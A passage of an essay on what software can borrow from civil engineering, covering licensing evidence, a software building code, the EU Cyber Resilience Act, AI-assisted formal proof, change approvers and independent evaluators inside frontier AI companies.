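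Hur and colleagues measured engineers' pay and working hours, but not safety. They scored the strictness of each state's licensing rules between 2001 and 2012, using requirements such as degrees, experience and exams. After adjusting for differences between workers and states, they estimated that engineers in the strictest states earned 0.7 percent more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pay should have risen if licensing kept many people out of engineering, so the result suggests that the rules exclude few engineers, partly because so many are exempt. The data included the state where each engineer worked but not whether the engineer held a licence, so the study may have underestimated the effect.

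It would be very difficult to test directly whether licensing makes bridges safer. If design errors bring down one bridge in 240,000 each year, a state with 5,000 bridges would expect one such collapse about every 48 years. Most states also passed their licensing laws decades before anyone kept a national list of collapses.

The midwifery study may be the best guide to where licensing would help with software. Many midwives at the time had little formal training, so even a basic requirement could exclude dangerous practices or force them to learn safer ones. A licence might do the same for a small company that lets an inexperienced programmer write medical device software. Licensing would have done less at Boeing, where experienced engineers misjudged how pilots would react to a faulty sensor.

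## Which practices of civil engineering can software adopt?

Besides licensing, software companies could adopt civil engineering's binding technical rules, independent checks, named approvers and outside inspection. But some specialists think software is inherently harder to protect than a bridge, which would limit what any of these practices could achieve.

### Bridges and networked computers

Denning and Denning (2016) compared bridges with networked computers in *Cybersecurity Is Harder Than Building Bridges*, published in American Scientist. People rarely attack bridges except in wartime, they note, but criminals and governments attack computers all the time because computers hold valuable data and attackers run little risk. A computer also has to control who can read or change each file, while most bridges let everyone across. An employee who opens the wrong attachment can let an intruder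 into a company's network, whereas a careless driver seldom does more than damage a guardrail.

Computers also have far more parts than bridges. Windows 10 had about 50 million lines of code, any of which might contain a mistake, and Microsoft kept changing them, while a bridge stays much the same for decades. Because computers connect to one another, an attack or a failure can spread between them.

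Some of the Dennings' figures are out of date, and one was misleading when they used it. They cited a Wikipedia list of fewer than 100 bridge failures worldwide since 2000, but Cook estimates about 128 collapses a year in the United States alone. They were also somewhat reassured that the number of newly reported vulnerabilities had levelled off at 4,000 to 7,500 a year. The CVE Program published about 48,000 in 2025, partly because more organisations now look for and report them.

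Only some of these differences depend on attackers. Without attackers, computers would need much simpler access controls, and a defect that no ordinary customer encounters in 5,000 years would again be nearly harmless. User error, size, constant change and connectivity would still cause failures. No attacker was involved when a GitLab engineer deleted a database, when Intrado's counter overflowed, or when CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update.

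Attackers also make rules less durable, because they look for whatever a security rule leaves out. A good rule about foundations stays useful for decades because floods don't adapt to it. Civil engineering practices should therefore work best against accidents and the most familiar methods of attack.

The Dennings also note that the computer scientist Frederick Cohen proved in the 1980s that no antivirus program can detect every possible virus, and they know of no such theoretical limit on building safe bridges. But Cohen's result doesn't stop anyone from proving that one particular program is safe. The last difference on their list, market forces, isn't natural. Software makers escape most liability and hurry to release their products before competitors do, and governments can change the liability rules directly.

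### A building code for software

The computer security researcher Carl Landwehr proposed a building code for software in a Communications of the ACM article, *We Need a Building Code For Building Code*. He compared security staff to firefighters in a medieval town whose builders keep putting up firetraps. Building codes arose largely to stop fires from spreading through cities. Landwehr wanted the software industry to write its own rules, as builders and architects do, and governments to adopt them later. He called waiting for legislation "wishful thinking" because the industry had fought off nearly every attempt at regulation.

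The rules would deal mainly with coding mistakes, because attackers exploit those more often than design mistakes. An example is Heartbleed, a defect in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts internet traffic. OpenSSL did not check the size of a request, so an attacker could read private parts of the computer's memory. Apparently nobody noticed the defect for more than two years.

Memory-safe programming languages prevent this kind of mistake by stopping a program from reading or writing outside its allotted memory. An inspector would need only evidence that the company had used one. Landwehr wanted to leave out any rule that only experts could check by hand, since there would never be enough experts.

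*Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda* (Landwehr, 2015) describes an attempt to write such rules for medical devices. Forty people from industry, universities and government met for two days in November 2014. For each rule, their draft lists the vulnerabilities it would prevent and what the developer and the inspector would each need. Developers who don't use a memory-safe language could use only the safer parts of another language or add automatic protections, but these alternatives give less assurance. Landwehr compares the rules to specifying sound bricks and leaving the architecture to others.

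The draft left out the evidence that each rule works because, according to Landwehr, building codes don't usually cite evidence either and the submitted evidence varied widely in quality. AASHTO had a stronger basis for its load factors, which it chose after calculating the reliability of existing bridges. The group also had no plans to maintain the draft.

Google has since provided better evidence for memory-safe languages. In Android, its phone operating system, memory errors accounted for 76 percent of vulnerabilities in 2019 and less than 20 percent in 2025, after programmers had moved most new work to memory-safe languages. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google improved its testing over the same years, so the languages may not explain the whole decline.

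A rule requiring memory-safe languages would have prevented Heartbleed but not the Equifax breach, because the vulnerable program at Equifax, Apache Struts, was already written in one. The rule would only partly have helped with the CrowdStrike outage. It would have kept Falcon from reading invalid memory, but the programmers would still have had to decide what Falcon should do instead, because a program that stops inside the Windows kernel can also crash the computer.

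Rewriting old programs in a new language is expensive, and a building code can have other drawbacks. California YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more housing, argues that industry has too much influence over the International Code Council, which writes the model rules for most American buildings. A side agreement guarantees homebuilders four of the eleven seats on its residential panels, and established suppliers can delay cheaper materials. Officials who vote on the rules risk their careers if a building proves unsafe, but not if it costs too much. Large software companies could use a building code for software against smaller rivals in the same way.

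Building codes also have a mixed record. Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, estimated that Florida's rules cut losses from wind damage by up to 72 percent and saved about $6 for each extra dollar of construction cost, but Cook and colleagues found no clear effect of new design rules on bridge collapses. Florida's rules followed a hurricane that had exposed a lot of poor construction, so a building code may help most where builders have been neglecting known precautions. Software is more like Florida's houses than like bridges in this respect.

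### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the closest thing to a compulsory building code for ordinary software. It covers most hardware and software that companies sell in the EU. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027 (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). From then, products must reach the market with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Manufacturers must track each product's components, fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, usually for at least five years.

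Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and national authorities can take their products off the market. In a survey the Dennings quoted, nearly half of companies said they knowingly released vulnerable apps at least 80 percent of the time. From 2027, it will be illegal in the EU to release an app with a known vulnerability that attackers could exploit.

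Reporting duties under the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* are already in force. According to the European Commission's page on reporting, a warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe security incident. These duties also cover products that were on sale before the law took effect, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

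The Act doesn't apply to every kind of software:

| Software | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A commercial phone app and the maker's server that it depends on | Yes, to both |
| A firewall | Yes, and an independent body must check it |
| A website where people dispute errors in their credit records | No |
| A free program that volunteers maintain without earning money from it | No |
| The same free program inside a product on sale | Yes, and the product's maker is responsible |

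The Act would not have covered Equifax's leak, the largest in the earlier comparison, because the data leaked through a website, although European data protection law would have. The Act is also about security, so a program that adds up a construction bid wrongly, as Timberline's did, could comply with every requirement.

Open-source developers worried that the Act would make volunteers responsible for programs they give away, so lawmakers exempted individual contributors and created lighter duties for "stewards", organisations such as foundations that support free programs meant for commercial use. Article 24 of the Act requires stewards to have a written cybersecurity policy and to encourage developers to handle vulnerabilities well, but regulators can't fine them. A manufacturer that builds a free program into its product has to check it, much as a bridge contractor is responsible for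 the steel it buys.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers assess their own compliance for most products. These assessments will be hard to judge until technical standards specify what the Act demands. Its essential requirements include "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" (reproduced in Danish Standards' *Cyber Resilience Act and the horizontal standards*, 2025), which is about as vague as the "reasonable" security in the FTC's failed order against LabMD.

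The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are on the way, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. In July, cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) reported that the Commission had drafted a two-month extension of that year's deadlines for writing the standards. The Commission did not extend the manufacturers' deadline.

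One advantage of general wording is that the law doesn't have to change each time attackers improve. Bridge designers don't have this problem, since the weight of asphalt stays the same. The Act requires "state of the art" protection of data without naming an encryption method. Around the start of December 2026, the US National Security Agency and eight large technology companies urged organisations to move quickly to encryption that quantum computers can't break. If that becomes normal practice, the Act will in effect start to require it.

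Manufacturers object mainly to the Act's timing and breadth. Heckler and Dose (2026), writing for the Federation of German Industries, asked the EU to postpone the Act until the standards are ready and to remove low-risk products from it. By early December 2026, the EU had not moved the 2027 date. A separate package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, would let companies file incident reports under several EU laws in one place. The Council of the EU announced in October that governments had agreed on their position on the package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the original proposal would merge the reporting channels but keep the separate deadlines.

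Nobody can yet say whether the Act makes products safer, because the duties most likely to do so haven't begun.

### Checking a program by proof

Washington's bridge checkers can redo a designer's calculations from the start, while software reviewers mostly read the changes and run tests. A mathematical proof goes further because it can cover every possible input.

First, somebody writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof, in a language such as Lean or Coq, that the program does this for every allowed input. Finally, a small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

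Suppose the program sorts a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list would meet it, since an empty list is in order. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A proof shows only that the program meets its specification, and the checker can't detect whether the specification describes what people wanted.

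Programs that have been proved correct have done well in tests. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested 11 compilers, which translate code into computer instructions, on random programs. They found mistakes in every compiler, but none in the parts of one, CompCert, that its makers had proved correct.

The obstacle to proving that software meets its specification was the labor required. Researchers in Australia needed about 20 person-years to do this for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, Windows 10 would have taken about 115,000 person-years. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2018) reported in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* that many practitioners saw promise in formal methods but found them hard to learn, expensive and difficult to maintain.

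AI has recently made the proofs themselves much easier to produce. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when Anthropic's coding agent could complete many steps alone but needed an expert to manage it. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the best models crossed a threshold in late 2025. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) report that an agent proved all 318 theorems in a library, where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) applied AI agents to three real programs with almost no human work. The agents produced more than 1,200 checked theorems and found real defects in a drone's autopilot.

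Proof suits AI because a proof checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, so nobody has to trust the AI. An AI that reviews another AI's work might make the same mistakes, as the separate programmers did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A proof checker is therefore closer to an independent check than a second reader is.

A proof covers only what its specification includes, and a program also depends on the software beneath it. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a proved version of zlib, a widely used data-compression program, with random inputs. The proved code made no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to figures that jmason.ie (2026) quotes. But the test found two defects outside the proofs, including one in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program needs to run. Decades earlier, the philosopher James Fetzer argued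 that a proof about a model of a program can't guarantee what happens on a real machine.

Formal proof would have helped less with the Boeing 737 MAX, because the mistake was in the requirements and a proof might only have confirmed that the flight-control software, MCAS, met them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* therefore recommends reviewing and testing specifications more carefully now that AI can write the proofs.

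The other difficulty is that software changes often. A change to a program can invalidate its existing proofs (*ProofCoder*, 2026), so a team that releases updates every day would have to keep repairing them. AI should also make the repairs cheaper, but in May, Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) said that proved code was still too expensive for most companies to use. Proofs are probably best used first on small parts that rarely change and that many programs share, such as encryption and compression.

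### A named person who approves risky changes

A software company could adapt Washington's rule on sealing changes to bridges by requiring a named engineer to approve high-risk changes, such as those that affect personal data or emergency calls. Before approving a change, the engineer would confirm that someone had tested it and that the team could undo it. The engineer wouldn't need a licence, and most small changes wouldn't need this approval.

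Many companies already require a manager or committee to approve software changes. In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that teams needing approval from outside the team released changes less often and recovered from failures more slowly, while their changes failed just as often. Companies with fragile systems may demand more approvals, so the survey doesn't prove that the approvals caused the delays. But it doesn't support requiring approval from someone too far from the work to judge it. An approver would have to know the system and have time to examine the change.

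In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would adopt a rule of this kind after several outages, requiring a senior engineer to approve changes that junior and mid-level engineers made with AI. Amazon disputed parts of the report and said only one of the outages involved AI tools and none came from AI-written code. Outsiders can't tell how strictly Amazon applies the rule or whether it has prevented any failures.

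The time needed for approval depends on how many changes count as high-risk. Suppose a company has 800 developers who each submit 44 changes a month, about the rate He and colleagues recorded in April 2026. Together they submit about 35,000 changes a month. If 5 percent are high-risk and each takes a senior engineer half an hour to examine, approval takes about 880 hours a month, or the full-time work of five or six people. If a company doesn't set aside this time, its engineers will approve changes they haven't read.

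A signature also matters less if the signer faces no consequences. The Cyber Resilience Act requires someone to sign a declaration that each product complies, but it holds the manufacturer responsible. British regulators have gone further and fined TSB's former chief information officer personally. The main objection, which Warden raised about licensing, is that an executive can replace an approver who refuses to sign. The refusal would at least leave a record that a court or regulator could ask for.

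### Inspectors inside AI companies

Inspectors check bridges on a schedule, even when nobody has reported a problem. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models, have recently begun to allow outside inspections too.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first such state law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

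Two companies have meanwhile made voluntary arrangements with outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its employees'. It likened them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

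METR's first results show why access to internal data matters. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025. METR also said that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration. Outsiders could not have established this from published documents.

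But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, whereas the NTSB publishes much of its evidence about a collapse. Anthropic's reason may be sound, since a competitor could copy a research method more easily than a bridge. But a company could also give that reason to hide something embarrassing, and readers can't check which is the case here.

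Research on pollution suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the inspector. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors. In an experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR's criticism shows that such evaluators can still be frank, but a company could decline to renew an arrangement with one it found too critical.

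Inspectors can also miss things, as they did with the bowed plates in Minneapolis. An annual audit may suit a bridge better than an AI company, which can release several new models between audits.

### What civil engineering could take from software

Wayne asked the 17 people who had worked in both software and another engineering field what each field could learn from the other. For software, they mostly wanted more time to think before writing a program, which would cost less than a building code or an inspector. A former civil engineer said that two or three more days of design would probably have avoided some of the pitfalls on past projects. Wayne doesn't think software teams should plan as thoroughly as bridge designers do, because software teams can learn so much by trying things out.

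Interviewees also admired how openly programmers share what they know. Programmers hold conferences for one another and publish free lessons and tools, and many learned the job this way. Most other engineering fields have only academic conferences and trade shows, so engineers may know little about how others in their field work. Several interviewees asked Wayne how their experience compared with other people's. Engineers could copy the conferences and lessons more easily than the free tools, because laboratory equipment will always cost more than a software download. They would also have to protect their clients' secrets, as CROSS does when it removes names from its reports.

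Almost every interviewee mentioned version control, which records each change to a program, who made it and why, and can restore any earlier version. Washington's transport department numbers and explains each revision to a bridge's plans, but people in many fields still save copies of a file under slightly different names. Version control works best on plain text. Diagrams and spreadsheets are harder to compare, although GitHub can already show the differences between two versions of some engineering drawings.

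At the Hyatt Regency, version control would have recorded when the design changed from one set of rods to two and who accepted the change, but it would not have made anyone calculate the load on the new joints. To require that calculation, the firm would have needed to copy another practice from software teams, which often set up their systems to block a change until it passes its tests.
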